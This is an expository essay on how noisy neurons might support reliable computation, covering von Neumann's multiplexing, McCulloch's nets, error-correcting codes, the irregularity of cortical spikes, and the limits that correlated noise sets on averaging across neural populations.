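A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five millionths of a second, would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. A quarter more wires would make it 1,600 times more reliable. For the brain, von Neumann assumed 10¹³ basic parts, each performing ten operations per second. He counted synapses as well as neurons. To keep serious errors 10,000 years apart, the bundles would need 23,000 to 28,000 wires. Even with an error every six months, they would need about 19,000.

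Replacing each wire with a bundle of 20,000 takes three layers of 20,000 gates, or 60,000 parts, for every gate in the original design. That was far too many for the engineers of 1952, but von Neumann thought it "not necessarily unreasonable" for the brain, at least on grounds of size. If the parts were whole neurons, the brain's 86 billion would make only about 1.4 million reliable gates.

Multiplexing shows that a machine can carry out exact logic with unreliable parts, so noisy neurons don't prove that a brain computes imprecisely. An experimenter could delete a wire from a multiplexed machine, swap two wires in the same bundle, or randomly change which wires from two bundles meet at each gate, and the answer would almost certainly stay the same. But connecting a whole bundle to the wrong set of gates would make the machine compute something else.

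The scheme does not prove that brains work this way. Von Neumann saw a likeness between his machines and nervous systems, which follow rigid plans on a large scale and look statistical in fine detail. But he thought his machines followed a fixed plan "too slavishly" and real nervous systems were more flexible.

### McCulloch's objection

Von Neumann took the problem to Warren McCulloch, whose networks of idealised neurons he had borrowed for the lectures. In *Anastomotic Nets Combating Noise*, McCulloch objected that in von Neumann's scheme "the neurons had to be too good and the bundles too big". The scheme assumed neurons that failed only once in 200 times, which was better than McCulloch expected to find in a brain. Even with such neurons, it needed 5,000 to compute an operation and another 10,000 to restore the signal for the operation to fail only once in a million times.

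McCulloch, in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, attributes much of the need for so many neurons to the choice of neurons with only two inputs. Such a neuron receives one wire from each bundle, so it cannot correct an error on either wire. If every neuron instead receives all the wires of both bundles, it can respond to the signal carried by most of the wires in each. One layer of ten neurons then achieves the same reliability as von Neumann's 15,000. Ten are enough because, by a rough calculation, if each errs independently once in 200 times, four or more will err together only about once in eight million times.

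This improvement depends on the assumption that a neuron with many inputs fails no more often than a neuron with few. Jack Cowan, one of McCulloch's collaborators, calls this assumption crucial in *Neuronal Nets*. McCulloch defended it by pointing out that the neurons with the most connections are also the largest and therefore the most stable.

Extra inputs also help only if they carry the same message. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) includes a network in which some units must switch on when any one of 256 different signals is on. If its builder made r copies of every part but added no restoring stages, a unit whose 256 signals should all be off would receive an average of 256 × r × e false inputs, and it would switch on by mistake if it received more than r/2. Once e is above 1/512, adding copies makes a mistake more likely.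 So McCulloch's richly connected neurons would still need some way to correct errors in their inputs when they combine many different signals.

### Keeping the same function when every threshold moves

McCulloch wrote in *The Stability of Biological Systems* that von Neumann used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds of his neurons, and still think, speak and walk. Bundles can't explain this, because a drug that moves every threshold in the same direction makes all the neurons in a bundle err together, and a vote can't correct an error they all share. Yet anaesthetised patients keep breathing, even though McCulloch estimated that ether raises thresholds in the cortex and spinal cord by about 200 per cent.

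His answer was a net in which changes in individual neurons cancel out. Three neurons are enough to show the principle. Neurons P and Q both receive inputs A and B, and both inhibit a third neuron, R, which fires spontaneously unless inhibited. P fires when two inputs are active. Q would need three, so it never fires. One inhibitory signal silences R. R therefore stops firing only when A and B are both active, so the net computes NAND.

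Suppose a drug lowers every threshold by one step. P now fires when at least one input is active, Q fires when both are, and R stops firing only if it receives two inhibitory signals. If only A is active, only P fires, and R keeps firing. If A and B are both active, P and Q both fire and R stops. All three neurons now follow different rules than before, but the net still computes NAND. If the thresholds drop by another step, R fires whatever the inputs are. McCulloch compared the limits of such nets to convulsion and coma.

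These nets survive a disturbance because of their exact design, so they would fail the deletion test. If P dies while the thresholds are normal, nothing ever silences R. They also don't protect against the errors von Neumann had in mind. McCulloch concedes in *Three of von Neumann's Biological Questions* that the nets don't become more reliable from layer to layer if neurons fire or fail at random regardless of their inputs. A brain would need some protection against both independent errors and shared shifts.

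McCulloch's group did better with disturbances that change a neuron's response to only some input patterns. His collaborators Manuel Blum and Eugene Prange arranged nets so that these changes did not affect the output. When each neuron has 100 inputs, a neuron in the first layer can respond either way to about 90 per cent of the possible input patterns without causing an error. Such a net needs no error correction as long as the disturbances stay within those limits.

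### Units that take part in many functions

Repeating a message is a wasteful way to protect it. Hamming's code protects four bits with seven memory cells, while keeping three copies of each bit would take twelve. In *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, Cowan and Winograd used codes of this kind within the computation itself. Each layer of their networks decodes the signals it receives, computes with them and encodes the results for the next layer. Many units work together on each function, and each unit contributes to many functions.

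They proved that a designer can make errors in such a network arbitrarily rare, except in the final outputs. The number of units per function only has to exceed a minimum, which depends on how much a unit can compute despite its noise. Claude Shannon had proved a similar result for messages sent over a noisy line.

McCulloch concluded that a unit in one of these networks has no function of its own, and that a physiologist who asks what it does might as well ask what the third letter of English words does. Neuroscientists often find neurons that respond to a mixture of things. An exact code can produce such neurons too, so they are not by themselves evidence for the statistical picture.

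Cowan and Winograd also had to assume that complicated units fail no more often than simple ones, and their scheme depends on this assumption more than McCulloch's bundles do. Each unit has to decode, compute and encode without adding errors of its own, which would be hard for one neuron. Cowan later suggested that each unit in the theory is best understood as a group of simpler cells. He also came to think that ambiguous stimuli, and perhaps wrong connections, were a more serious problem for brains than random firing.

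A recent design uses neurons more like those that McCulloch worried about. Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, consider neurons with graded outputs that vary randomly and synapses that sometimes fail to transmit. Simple repetition does little to reduce graded noise, because averaging N neurons reduces it only by a factor of √N. Von Neumann had encountered the same problem when he considered representing a graded number by the fraction of wires active in a bundle. Even with 20,000 wires, an operation left an error of about 1 per cent, which would build up over a calculation.

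Zlokapa and colleagues borrow a code from grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at regularly spaced places. Different groups of grid cells have different spacings, and each group indicates only where the animal is within that group's repeating interval. If the spacings are 3, 5 and 7 steps, for example, an animal at step 52 is 1, 2 and 3 steps into the three intervals, and no other position below 105 gives the same combination. If the animal uses only a small part of that range, most combinations match none of the positions it uses. A network can then detect that a noisy combination is wrong and replace it with the nearest valid one.

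The calculated network, with ten different spacings and 3,000 repeats of each, can compute reliably even when about 70 per cent of synaptic transmissions fail. Zlokapa and colleagues put the failure rate in real neurons at about 50 per cent, and their estimate of the other noise is also within the range the network can tolerate. This answers half of McCulloch's objection, since the neurons no longer have to be more reliable than real ones, but the scheme still uses thousands of repeats. It also assumes that neurons vary independently. Grid cells use this kind of code for position, but nobody has shown that brains use it to protect their computations.

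### Passing errors, permanent loss and wrong wiring

A vote is good at correcting temporary errors because a part that fails now will probably work next time. A dead or stuck part gives the same wrong signal every time, so the vote can tolerate fewer errors from the other parts. Suppose two of the three inputs to a majority gate become random, while the third is still right 99 per cent of the time. The two random inputs are both wrong in a quarter of all votes, so the gate errs about 25 per cent of the time.

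Cowan describes a solution that W. H. Pierce published in 1965. Each input gets a voting weight equal to

log((1 − p) / p)

where p is the probability that this input is wrong. A random input has a p of one half and a weight of zero, so in the example the gate would follow the good input and err only 1 per cent of the time. The gate can estimate the weights by counting how often each input agrees with its own output, provided that the output is mostly right to begin with. This makes it a threshold unit that learns its weights, like the units of an artificial neural network. A brain that adjusts its synapses could deal with lost neurons in a similar way, but it would need time and some indication of which inputs to trust.

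The same network can respond very differently to temporary errors and to the permanent loss of neurons. Theilman and Aimone (2026), in *Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm for Scientific Computing*, simulated spiking neurons that solve an equation from physics on a grid of points, with 16 neurons for each point. They could remove up to 32 per cent of the neurons at random before accuracy fell significantly. In a separate test, they could delete up to 90 per cent of the spikes at random at every time step while the error stayed within a factor of ten.

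The network keeps working when neurons are lost because the surviving neurons receive feedback about the remaining error and fire more to compensate. With half the neurons gone, large errors appeared only at a few points that had lost too many by chance. Theilman and Aimone point out that some conventional methods for such equations can fail after a single wrong bit. But the equation determines the strength of each connection in their network, so the cells are not randomly connected. They did not test what happens when connections are wrong.

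Wrong wiring is permanent, like cell death, but a misdirected fibre also delivers a signal meant for somewhere else. In von Neumann's bundles, a wire can reach the wrong gate within the right set without doing harm, but one that reaches the wrong set delivers an unrelated bit, which will be wrong about half the time. McCulloch asked neuroanatomists how many axons go completely astray, and they guessed between 2 and 10 per cent. If 5 per cent of the wires in a network of two-input NAND gates went astray, about 2.5 per cent of the gates would give a wrong output at any moment, more than twice what von Neumann's scheme allows. Cowan and Winograd proved that their networks can also correct wrong connections if these are rare enough, and the limit depends on the redundancy of the network and the capacity of its units.

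## Whether irregular firing is noise, hidden signal or precise code

In von Neumann's and McCulloch's models, every neuron has a fixed chance of failing. Physiologists cannot observe such failures directly. They see only that cortical neurons fire at irregular intervals and respond differently from trial to trial. This variability could be noise, a signal about something nobody measured, or part of a code that depends on exact spike times.

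### How irregular cortical neurons are

The Fano factor, the variance of a spike count divided by its mean, measures how much the number of spikes varies between trials. The coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the intervals between spikes divided by their mean, measures how irregular the timing is. A neuron that fired at perfectly regular intervals would score 0 on both. A Poisson process, in which a spike is equally likely at every moment regardless of earlier spikes, scores 1 on both. If such a process averages 100 spikes per trial, the count will typically differ from that average by about 10.

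Softky and Koch (1993), in *The Highly Irregular Firing of Cortical Cells*, analysed recordings from two visual areas of awake macaque monkeys. Firing rates there fall by about half soon after a stimulus appears, and this decline alone would make the intervals between spikes look uneven. They therefore sorted each cell's intervals into ten groups by the firing rate at the time, and calculated the coefficient of variation (CV) for each group. Most values were between 0.5 and 1.

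*The Variable Discharge of Cortical Neurons* (Shadlen and Newsome, 1998) reports a typical Fano factor in the cortex of about 1 to 1.5. In one of its examples, a monkey watched the same two seconds of flickering dots 210 times while an electrode recorded a motion-sensitive cell. The cell's firing rate rose and fell at the same moments on every trial, between roughly 15 and 220 spikes per second, but the individual spikes did not line up. In one fairly steady stretch, the intervals between spikes averaged 7.35 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 5.28, which gives a CV of 0.72. Over 500 stretches of the recording, the variance of the spike count was about 1.3 times the mean.

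If each interval between spikes is independent of the one before, the Fano factor should be close to the square of the CV, so a CV below 1 should come with a Fano factor below 1. But cortical neurons often have a CV below 1 and a Fano factor above 1, probably because their firing rate also drifts from one trial to the next. This drift adds variance to the spike counts but has little effect on neighbouring intervals.

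### Where the variability could come from

Much of the suspicion falls on the synapse. When a spike arrives, the synapse may or may not release the chemical that carries the signal across, and Zlokapa and colleagues put the failure rate at about one half. Suppose a neuron fires exactly 100 times on every trial, and each spike gets across with probability 0.5. The receiving cell gets 50 signals on average, give or take 5, so a perfectly regular count has acquired a Fano factor of 0.5. In general, if the sender has a Fano factor F and the synapse transmits a fraction p of its spikes,

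transmitted Fano factor = 1 − p + pF

If a sender has an F of 1, the losses leave it at 1. Softky and Koch point out that a Poisson train that loses spikes at random is still a Poisson train, with a lower rate. Failed release can make regular firing irregular, but it cannot raise the variability above the Poisson level.

Failures also matter less if two neurons share several contacts. If five contacts each fail half the time, independently, all five fail together for only one spike in 32. *Philosophy of the Spike* (Brette, 2015) suggests that this could explain why a cortical cell responded reliably in experiments where researchers used light to activate the neurons that feed it.

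Other sources of variability add to these failures. Even when a synapse works, the size of its effect varies. The molecular channels that let current through a cell's membrane open and close partly at random. Each cell also receives spikes from thousands of others, whose activity changes with attention, movement and memory.

The mechanism that generates spikes probably contributes little to irregular firing. Holt, Softky and colleagues (1996) note that cortical cells fire irregularly in the living brain but highly repeatably in slices of tissue, where they are cut off from most of their normal inputs. Most of the irregularity must therefore come from the inputs, though explaining how is difficult.

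### Why a neuron with many inputs should fire regularly

A cortical neuron needs a push of about 20 millivolts to fire, and a single excitatory input (one that pushes it towards firing) supplies at most about 0.5. It therefore has to collect at least 40 inputs. Softky and Koch started with a simple cell that counts inputs arriving at random, fires when it reaches N, and starts again from zero. The time between its spikes is the sum of N random intervals. The average of that sum is N times as long as a single interval, but its standard deviation is only √N times as large, so

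CV = 1 / √N

If the cell fires after every 40 inputs, the CV is 0.16. To reach even 0.5, the lower end of what Softky and Koch measured, it would have to fire after only four.

Softky and Koch tried to account for the irregularity by making the model more realistic. Letting the inputs vary in size raises the CV by a factor of √2, to about 0.22. A real cell also leaks charge through its membrane in about 13 milliseconds. This leak makes slow firing more irregular, but a cell that fires 200 times per second loses little charge between spikes. To fire irregularly at that rate, it would need to lose its charge within a fraction of a millisecond, or to fire after only one or two inputs. They also simulated a cell from a cat's visual cortex in detail, with 186 segments of dendrite. At one level of input it emitted 104.6 spikes per trial, give or take 1.5, whereas a Poisson process would vary by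 about 10.

They concluded that real neurons either do not add up many inputs over time or receive inputs that arrive together. Their simulated cell fired irregularly when they added strong, fast currents to its outer dendrites, which made it respond only to inputs that arrived within about a millisecond of each other. If cortical cells work like this, an irregular spike train records when inputs coincided.

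### Excitation held in check by inhibition

Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Noise, neural codes and cortical organization*, proposed nearly the opposite, that the timing of spikes conveys "little, if any, information". They thought irregular firing was a by-product of how cortical cells handle too much input.

A cortical neuron has 3,000 to 10,000 synapses, and about 85 per cent of them are probably excitatory. If nothing opposed the excitation, 10 to 40 spikes arriving within 10 to 20 milliseconds would fire the cell. Shadlen and Newsome estimate that 100 active inputs would then drive it at 200 spikes per second or more, which is about as fast as cortical cells usually fire. The cell could not respond to stronger stimuli by firing faster.

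Three simulations show different ways a cell with 300 excitatory inputs, each firing 50 times per second, could itself fire about 50 times per second. In each, an excitatory spike moves the cell one step towards its threshold.

| Model | Steps to threshold | Time before an input fades | Inhibition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 150 | 20 ms | Negligible | Regular |
| Coincidence detector | 16 | 1 ms | Negligible | Irregular |
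| Balanced inputs | 15 | 20 ms | Matches excitation | Irregular |

The high threshold makes each input much weaker than in real cells, and it produces the regular firing that Softky and Koch had already ruled out. The coincidence detector requires the effect of each input to fade faster than it seems to in real cells. In the balanced model, inhibitory inputs push the voltage down about as often as excitatory inputs push it up. The voltage therefore wanders randomly, and the cell fires whenever the voltage reaches the threshold.

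Across 128 simulations of balanced cells, the average CV was 0.87. When Shadlen and Newsome made the input trains more or less regular, the output's CV changed only slightly. Input and output had the same CV at about 0.8, so a long chain of such cells would settle near the value found in cortex, however regular or irregular its initial input.

Softky replied that even a balanced cell fires just after a burst of excitation, so it still detects coincidences in a statistical sense. Shadlen and Newsome (1995), in *Is there a signal in the noise?*, tested this in their model. They took the inputs from the two milliseconds before a spike and replayed them at other times. The cell failed to fire 70 to 80 per cent of the time, because its response also depended on its voltage when the inputs arrived. They compared the pattern of spikes to tea leaves at the bottom of a cup, which show only whether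 the tea was strong or weak.

The replay shows that one spike is a poor indicator of the input that arrived in the two milliseconds before it. The cell is still deterministic, because the model has no internal noise and replaying all of its inputs from the start would reproduce every spike.

Experiments have also challenged the assumption that the inputs arrive independently. In *Input synchrony and the irregular firing of cortical neurons*, Stevens and Zador (1998) injected artificial synaptic currents into cells in brain slices. The cells fired irregularly enough when the currents imitated synchronous inputs, but not when they imitated independent ones. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* adds that recordings from living brains show quiet periods broken by large, brief jumps in voltage, whereas Shadlen and Newsome's model predicts small fluctuations that follow a bell curve.

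These results are stronger evidence against independent inputs than against balance. Brette cites recordings in which the voltage stays well below the threshold most of the time, so that only a fluctuation can make the cell fire. Either balanced inputs or occasional volleys of synchronous spikes would produce this behaviour. Synchrony alone does not establish a timing code, since two neurons may fire together only because a third drives both.

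### Irregular firing without any noise

Shadlen and Newsome set the balance between excitation and inhibition by hand. *A theory for self-sustained balanced states* (2025) points out that fine tuning would not be a robust way to maintain this balance, because real neurons differ so much from one another. Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky (1996) found in *Chaos in neuronal networks with balanced excitatory and inhibitory activity* that a network can reach the balance on its own. Each neuron in their model receives many inputs through fairly strong synapses, but only from a small fraction of the network.

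"Fairly strong" means that if a cell has K excitatory and K inhibitory inputs, a single input moves it by about 1/√K of the distance to its threshold. Suppose K is 1,000, and one input in ten fires during the time over which the cell adds them up. Excitation then averages 3.2 times what the cell needs to fire, with a chance variation of about 0.3 on the same scale. An equal amount of inhibition cancels the average, but the chance variations of the two combine to about 0.4. If K is 100,000, the average excitation grows to 32 times what the cell needs, but the variation left after the cancellation is still about 0.4. Adding inputs therefore does not average the fluctuations away, contrary to the assumption in Softky and Koch's argument.

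The network corrects its own imbalances. If excitation exceeds inhibition, the inhibitory neurons also fire more and bring the activity back down. The average activity is proportional to the strength of the external input, and reacts much faster than a single cell could.

Individual spikes are far less orderly. In *Chaotic Balanced State in a Model of Cortical Circuits*, van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky report nearly Poisson firing, even when the external input is constant. The network is also extremely sensitive to its starting state, so two copies that start out almost identical soon produce spike trains with nothing in common. This is deterministic chaos, as in weather. In von Neumann's terms, every part of such a network has an error rate of zero, yet an observer who recorded one neuron would take it for a noisy part.

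### Repeating the whole input

The chaos arises from the network, so a single neuron should respond reliably if it receives exactly the same input each time. In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) repeated the input to neurons in slices of rat cortex by blocking the synapses with drugs and injecting the same current each time through an electrode.

When Mainen and Sejnowski applied a constant current to a cell for 0.9 seconds, it fired nearly the same number of spikes each time, but their timing became less consistent between trials as the current continued. The timing of the first spike varied by 0.62 milliseconds and that of the last spike by 31 milliseconds. They then added rapid fluctuations like those that synapses produce, and repeated the same fluctuations on every trial. In the most reliable recordings from each cell, nearly all the spikes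 fell into clusters less than a millisecond wide, and they stayed aligned across trials to the end. Slower fluctuations made the timing less precise. The spikes tended to follow upward swings in current about as large as ten excitatory inputs would produce within 10 milliseconds.

The mechanism that generates spikes is therefore precise enough for a timing code. But Mainen and Sejnowski's experiment bypassed the synapses, and with them any failures of transmitter release, and they pointed out that precise spikes might have no use. A living brain may also never receive exactly the same input twice.

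Some of the variation in that input comes from the animal's own behaviour. For *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) tracked whisker touches as mice felt for objects, and recorded from layer 4, where signals from the whiskers enter the cortex. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came in brief windows just after a touch. The number of spikes per touch varied less than a Poisson process would, and often as little as is mathematically possible. For example, a cell that averages 1.5 spikes per touch must have a variance of at least 0.25, because spikes come in whole numbers, while a Poisson process with the same average has a variance of 1.5. An experimenter who ignored the whiskers would have mistaken the effect of the touches' timing for noise in the cells.

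The firing of cells further from the senses varies for more reasons that experimenters don't control. Brette describes an experiment in visual cortex in which researchers predicted much of a cell's departure from its usual response using other cells' departures on the same trial. De Paula, Jungmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Revealing stimulus-dependent dynamics through statistical complexity* that large recordings in mice have also linked patterns of population activity to the animals' spontaneous behaviour.

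De Paula and colleagues analysed recordings of about 54,000 neurons from the visual cortex of mice that watched for changes in a series of images. They added up the spikes of each local population and measured how much the total firing rate varied over time. The CV of this total rate was between 0.40 and 0.59 in different visual areas. When they shuffled each neuron's interspike intervals separately, which removed any coordination between cells, the CV fell to between 0.21 and 0.24, so the neurons' firing rates rise and fall together. The images account for some of this, since a new one appeared every 750 milliseconds. With a plain grey screen and no task, the CV in the primary visual cortex was 0.29, compared with 0.59 during the task.

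Variation with a known cause is not necessarily a signal. If a visual cell fires faster when the mouse runs, its spikes carry less information about the image, unless the cells that receive them can correct for the running. Recording from the visual cell alone cannot show whether they do.

### The effect of one added spike

If cortical networks are as chaotic as van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky's model, adding a single spike should change what many other neurons do. London, Roth and colleagues (2010) estimated from recordings in living rats that one extra spike leads to about 28 more in the neurons that receive it (*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*). If each of those had the same effect, there would be 784 extra spikes at the next step and about 22,000 at the one after. Inhibition prevents this growth but does not restore the original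 firing pattern.

London and colleagues inferred that much of the variability must be noise. Small accidents, such as a synapse failing to transmit, happen often in the brain, and each would soon alter spikes throughout the local network. This would disrupt any code that depended on the precise timing of every spike, so they concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates. They allowed for an exception, a code built on large, fast volleys of input strong enough to override the noise, but they rarely saw such volleys in their recordings.

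In a related experiment, reported in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) used light to make one neuron at a time fire a few extra spikes in the visual cortex of awake, resting mice, and watched 100 to 300 of its neighbours. About 15 per cent of the neighbours fired more within 132 milliseconds, and fewer than 1 per cent fired less. Doubling the number of added spikes increased the response by only about a fifth.

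They also trained a computer program to work out, from the neighbours' activity alone, which of up to ten neurons they had stimulated. It did much better than chance, and stayed above chance even without many of the most informative neurons. For a short time, then, the network spreads the information in a small disturbance over many cells, although a simple reading of London and colleagues might suggest that amplification erases it immediately. This is not evidence for a code of exact spike times, because the microscope took a picture only every 22 milliseconds, so the program was working with changes in how much each cell fired.

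### Why randomness does not establish a rate code

Brette thinks that arguments from variability to rate codes fail to address whether firing rates cause the network's later activity. On any theory, rates change with the stimulus. The oxygen level in the blood does too, but that doesn't show that the brain computes with oxygen. If rates do play this causal role, a theorist could replace every spike train with its rate and still predict what the network does next, much as physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature.

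Neurons whose spikes never line up with a repeated stimulus may still fire in time with each other. Suppose two neurons each fire 20 spikes per second at random times, but always together, and a third fires only when it receives spikes from both within a millisecond of each other. Each of the first two looks like a Poisson process on its own, yet the third fires 20 times per second. If the first neuron's spikes from one trial are combined with the second's from another, both rates stay the same, but the spikes coincide by chance less than once per second, and the third neuron almost stops firing.

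Brette raises a similar objection to the argument from chaos. Weather is chaotic, but a sharp drop in air pressure is still often followed by rain. A chaotic network can likewise repeat the same short sequence of spikes at unpredictable times and maintain strict relations between the firing of its neurons. Randomly generated spikes with the same average rates would lack these relations. London and colleagues' result makes it unlikely that cortex relies on long spike patterns locked to a stimulus, but it is weaker evidence against codes that use the relative timing of spikes over a few milliseconds.

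Experimenters also cannot dismiss coordination because it looks small. In a balanced cell with N inputs, independent fluctuations add an amount proportional to N to the variance of the total input. If each pair of inputs has a correlation c, their shared fluctuations add about cN². With 1,000 inputs, a correlation of only 0.001, which most experiments could not tell from zero, doubles the variance, and the cell's firing depends on that variance.

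Brette goes too far in concluding that the rate view has almost no empirical or theoretical support and that its defenders should bear the burden of proof. Average activity in van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky's networks follows simple laws, so at least those networks can be reduced to rates. Brette replies that such derivations need sparse random wiring or a lot of independent noise in each neuron, whereas real cortex has clusters and many two-way connections. This gives reason to doubt that the reduction holds everywhere. But his examples show only that networks can depend on relative timing, and showing that a brain does would take separate evidence.

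### A code in which each spike corrects an error

Sophie Denève, Christian Machens and colleagues have developed a theory in which spikes look random because they are precisely coordinated. The model neurons jointly keep an estimate of a changing quantity, such as the position of an arm. Every spike adds a fixed amount to the estimate, which otherwise fades. A neuron's voltage represents the difference between the true value and the estimate, and the neuron fires only if its spike would reduce that difference.

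Suppose ten identical neurons represent a constant value of 10, each spike adds 1 to their estimate, and the estimate fades by 1 per cent per millisecond. If the estimate is too low by E, a spike changes the error to E − 1, which is an improvement only if E is greater than 0.5. So as soon as the error passes 0.5, one neuron fires and inhibits the other nine, because a second spike would make the error larger. The estimate then fades by about 0.1 per millisecond, so the next spike comes about 10 milliseconds later.

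Together, the ten neurons fire 100 times per second at regular intervals. Tiny differences between them determine which one fires each time, so each neuron fires about ten times per second at irregular intervals and never repeats its pattern. The estimate typically stays within 0.3 of the true value. If the neurons fired at the same average rates but independently, as Poisson processes, the typical error would be 2.2. Independent neurons would need about 60 times as many spikes, each with a proportionally smaller effect, to be as accurate.

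Larger simulations produce the statistics that physiologists find in cortex. In *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, a network whose output neurons contain no noise had CVs of 0.97 and 1.06 during two stages of a task. The Fano factor was about 1.4, and correlations between neurons never exceeded 0.001. Its spike trains looked just as random while the network held a value in memory and received no external noise. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* likewise describes a network that represents a stimulus stably while its spike trains vary widely.

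The same mechanism would compensate for a lost neuron. If one of the ten dies, the error still grows to 0.5, and one of the other nine fires. Each survivor now fires about 11 times per second instead of 10, and the estimate is as good as before. The network doesn't have to detect the damage or learn anything. In an ordinary pool without such feedback, the estimate would fall by a tenth until the cells that read it adjusted. Compensation fails when the survivors cannot fire fast enough, or when none of them can correct a particular error. For example, if the only neuron that can lower the estimate dies, the others cannot correct an estimate that is too high.

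This code therefore passes the deletion test, and identical neurons in it can be swapped, but it has stricter wiring requirements. In a network that represents several quantities at once, each neuron must inhibit the others according to how much their contributions overlap. Random connections would cancel the wrong errors. The inhibition must also arrive quickly, or several neurons will fire to correct the same error.

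Single-cell statistics cannot distinguish this theory from Shadlen and Newsome's, since both predict a CV near 1. But when the signal is constant, the combined activity of neurons that correct a shared error should be steadier than that of independent neurons. De Paula and colleagues found the opposite in mice, where the total varied more than in shuffled data. However, the images and the animals' state kept changing during their recordings, and a precise code would follow such changes. A fair test would hold the represented quantity constant and record most of the neurons that represent it.

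### What shifting spikes has shown so far

The ten-neuron example also shows roughly how much jitter such a code could tolerate. Randomly shifting each recorded spike by about 1 millisecond would hardly change the typical error of the estimate. Shifts of about 10 milliseconds would raise the error from 0.3 to 0.7, even though each neuron's firing rate would stay the same. A precise code therefore does not have to be precise to the millisecond. The error depends on how large the shifts are compared with the interval between spikes of the whole group.

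Shifting spikes far enough would also disrupt a rate code, so only small shifts can distinguish it from a precise timing code. Shadlen and Newsome's motion-sensitive cell could change its rate within about 10 milliseconds, so moving its spikes by 20 milliseconds would blur what they consider a rate signal.

One way to make the size of the shift explicit is a measure of the distance between two spike trains, which Ayala, Lareo and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time closed-loop protocol to assess neural variability in temporal coding*, use. It is the lowest total cost of turning one train into the other, when adding or removing a spike costs 1 and moving a spike by a time Δt costs

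q × Δt

If q is zero, only the number of spikes matters. If q is 50 per second, moving two spikes by 10 milliseconds each counts as much as adding one spike, and moving a spike by more than 40 milliseconds counts more than deleting it and inserting a new one. By trying different values of q, an analyst can find the precision at which responses to different stimuli are easiest to tell apart. Ayala and colleagues use the measure to recognise a pattern despite jitter and to trigger stimulation as soon as the pattern occurs. So far they have tried this on a model neuron, in software and as an electronic circuit, so it provides a tool for testing brains but no evidence about them yet.

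Analyses of real recordings give mixed results. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* reviews findings that in primary sensory cortex, spike times can reveal more about a stimulus than spike counts alone, but that much of the variation in spike times remains unexplained. As its title indicates, some patterns stretch or shrink from trial to trial. An analyst who compared spikes only at fixed times after the stimulus would count this stretching as jitter, even if the spikes kept their order and relative spacing.

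Spike timing can also carry information without being precise. *Information theoretic analysis of proprioceptive encoding during finger flexion* found that, in monkeys that bent a finger, the irregularity of a neuron's firing often carried information that its spike count did not. A cell might fire equally often in two situations but more unevenly in one, perhaps because excitation and inhibition had risen together. Such a code would survive small shifts in the timing of each spike, because it depends on the statistics of the intervals rather than on any single interval.

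All these analyses show what an observer can read from the spikes, but by Brette's standard they do not show what the brain uses. To show that, researchers would have to shift the timing of spikes in a living animal without changing their number, and test whether its behaviour changes. Millisecond timing clearly matters in some systems in owls and songbirds. In the cortex, the best evidence for precision comes from cells close to the senses, like those that Hires and colleagues recorded. That evidence concerns when the cells fire after a touch, not whether the mouse would notice if the spikes shifted.

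The experiment would also have to shift the spikes of many chosen neurons relative to one another, moving each neuron's spikes separately by a few milliseconds. If every neuron fired 5 milliseconds late, the error-correcting code and any code based on synchrony would lag slightly but keep their internal order. Ribeiro and colleagues could already make a single chosen neuron fire, but each of their light pulses lasted 100 milliseconds.

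## What pooling many noisy neurons can and cannot achieve

Averaging many neurons cancels most of their independent errors, but not the errors they share. Researchers can now record about 20,000 neurons at once in a mouse, but they still disagree about how far shared noise limits what a population can represent.

### Averaging neurons that share noise

Suppose N neurons respond equally to a stimulus, the noise in each response has variance s², and the noise in any two of them has correlation c. The variance of the summed response then has N terms of size s², one for each neuron, and N(N − 1) terms of size cs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

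s² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × c]

The 1/N term shrinks as the pool grows, but the other term approaches c. The table gives the typical error of the average (its standard deviation) as a fraction of s.

| Neurons in the pool | c = 0 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

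If the correlation c between neurons is 0.1, averaging 100 of them reduces the error to 0.33s, where s is the error of a single neuron, and adding more never brings it below 0.32s. A pool of any size is therefore no more accurate than ten independent neurons, or 1/c independent neurons in general. Pooling 20,000 of these neurons, the number of wires in von Neumann's bundles, would be only slightly more accurate than pooling 100.

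In *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020) trace the debate to experiments in which single neurons in a monkey's visual cortex signalled what was on the screen nearly as reliably as the monkey reported it. If the brain could average thousands of such neurons with independent noise, the monkey should have done far better than any one of them. In 1994 Ehud Zohary, Michael Shadlen and William Newsome proposed that similarly tuned neurons share some of their noise, which averaging cannot remove. They inferred that adding neurons to a pool beyond about 100 brings little improvement.

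### Neurons with different tuning

The floor applies to a reader that simply adds up identical neurons. Suppose instead that 50 neurons fire more when a grating tilts to the left and another 50 fire less, by the same amount, and that every pair still has a correlation of 0.1. A reader that subtracts the second group's average from the first's, and halves the result, keeps the whole signal. The noise common to both groups cancels, and the variance that remains is

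s² × (1 − c)/N

where N counts both groups. With 100 neurons the typical error is 0.095s instead of 0.33s, and it keeps falling as the groups grow.

In the mouse, however, Rumyantsev and colleagues found that noise correlations were about twice as large between active cells that responded similarly to two gratings as between cells that responded differently. If the correlation is 0.1 within each group and 0.05 between them, subtraction removes only part of the shared noise, so the error again has a floor, this time 0.16s.

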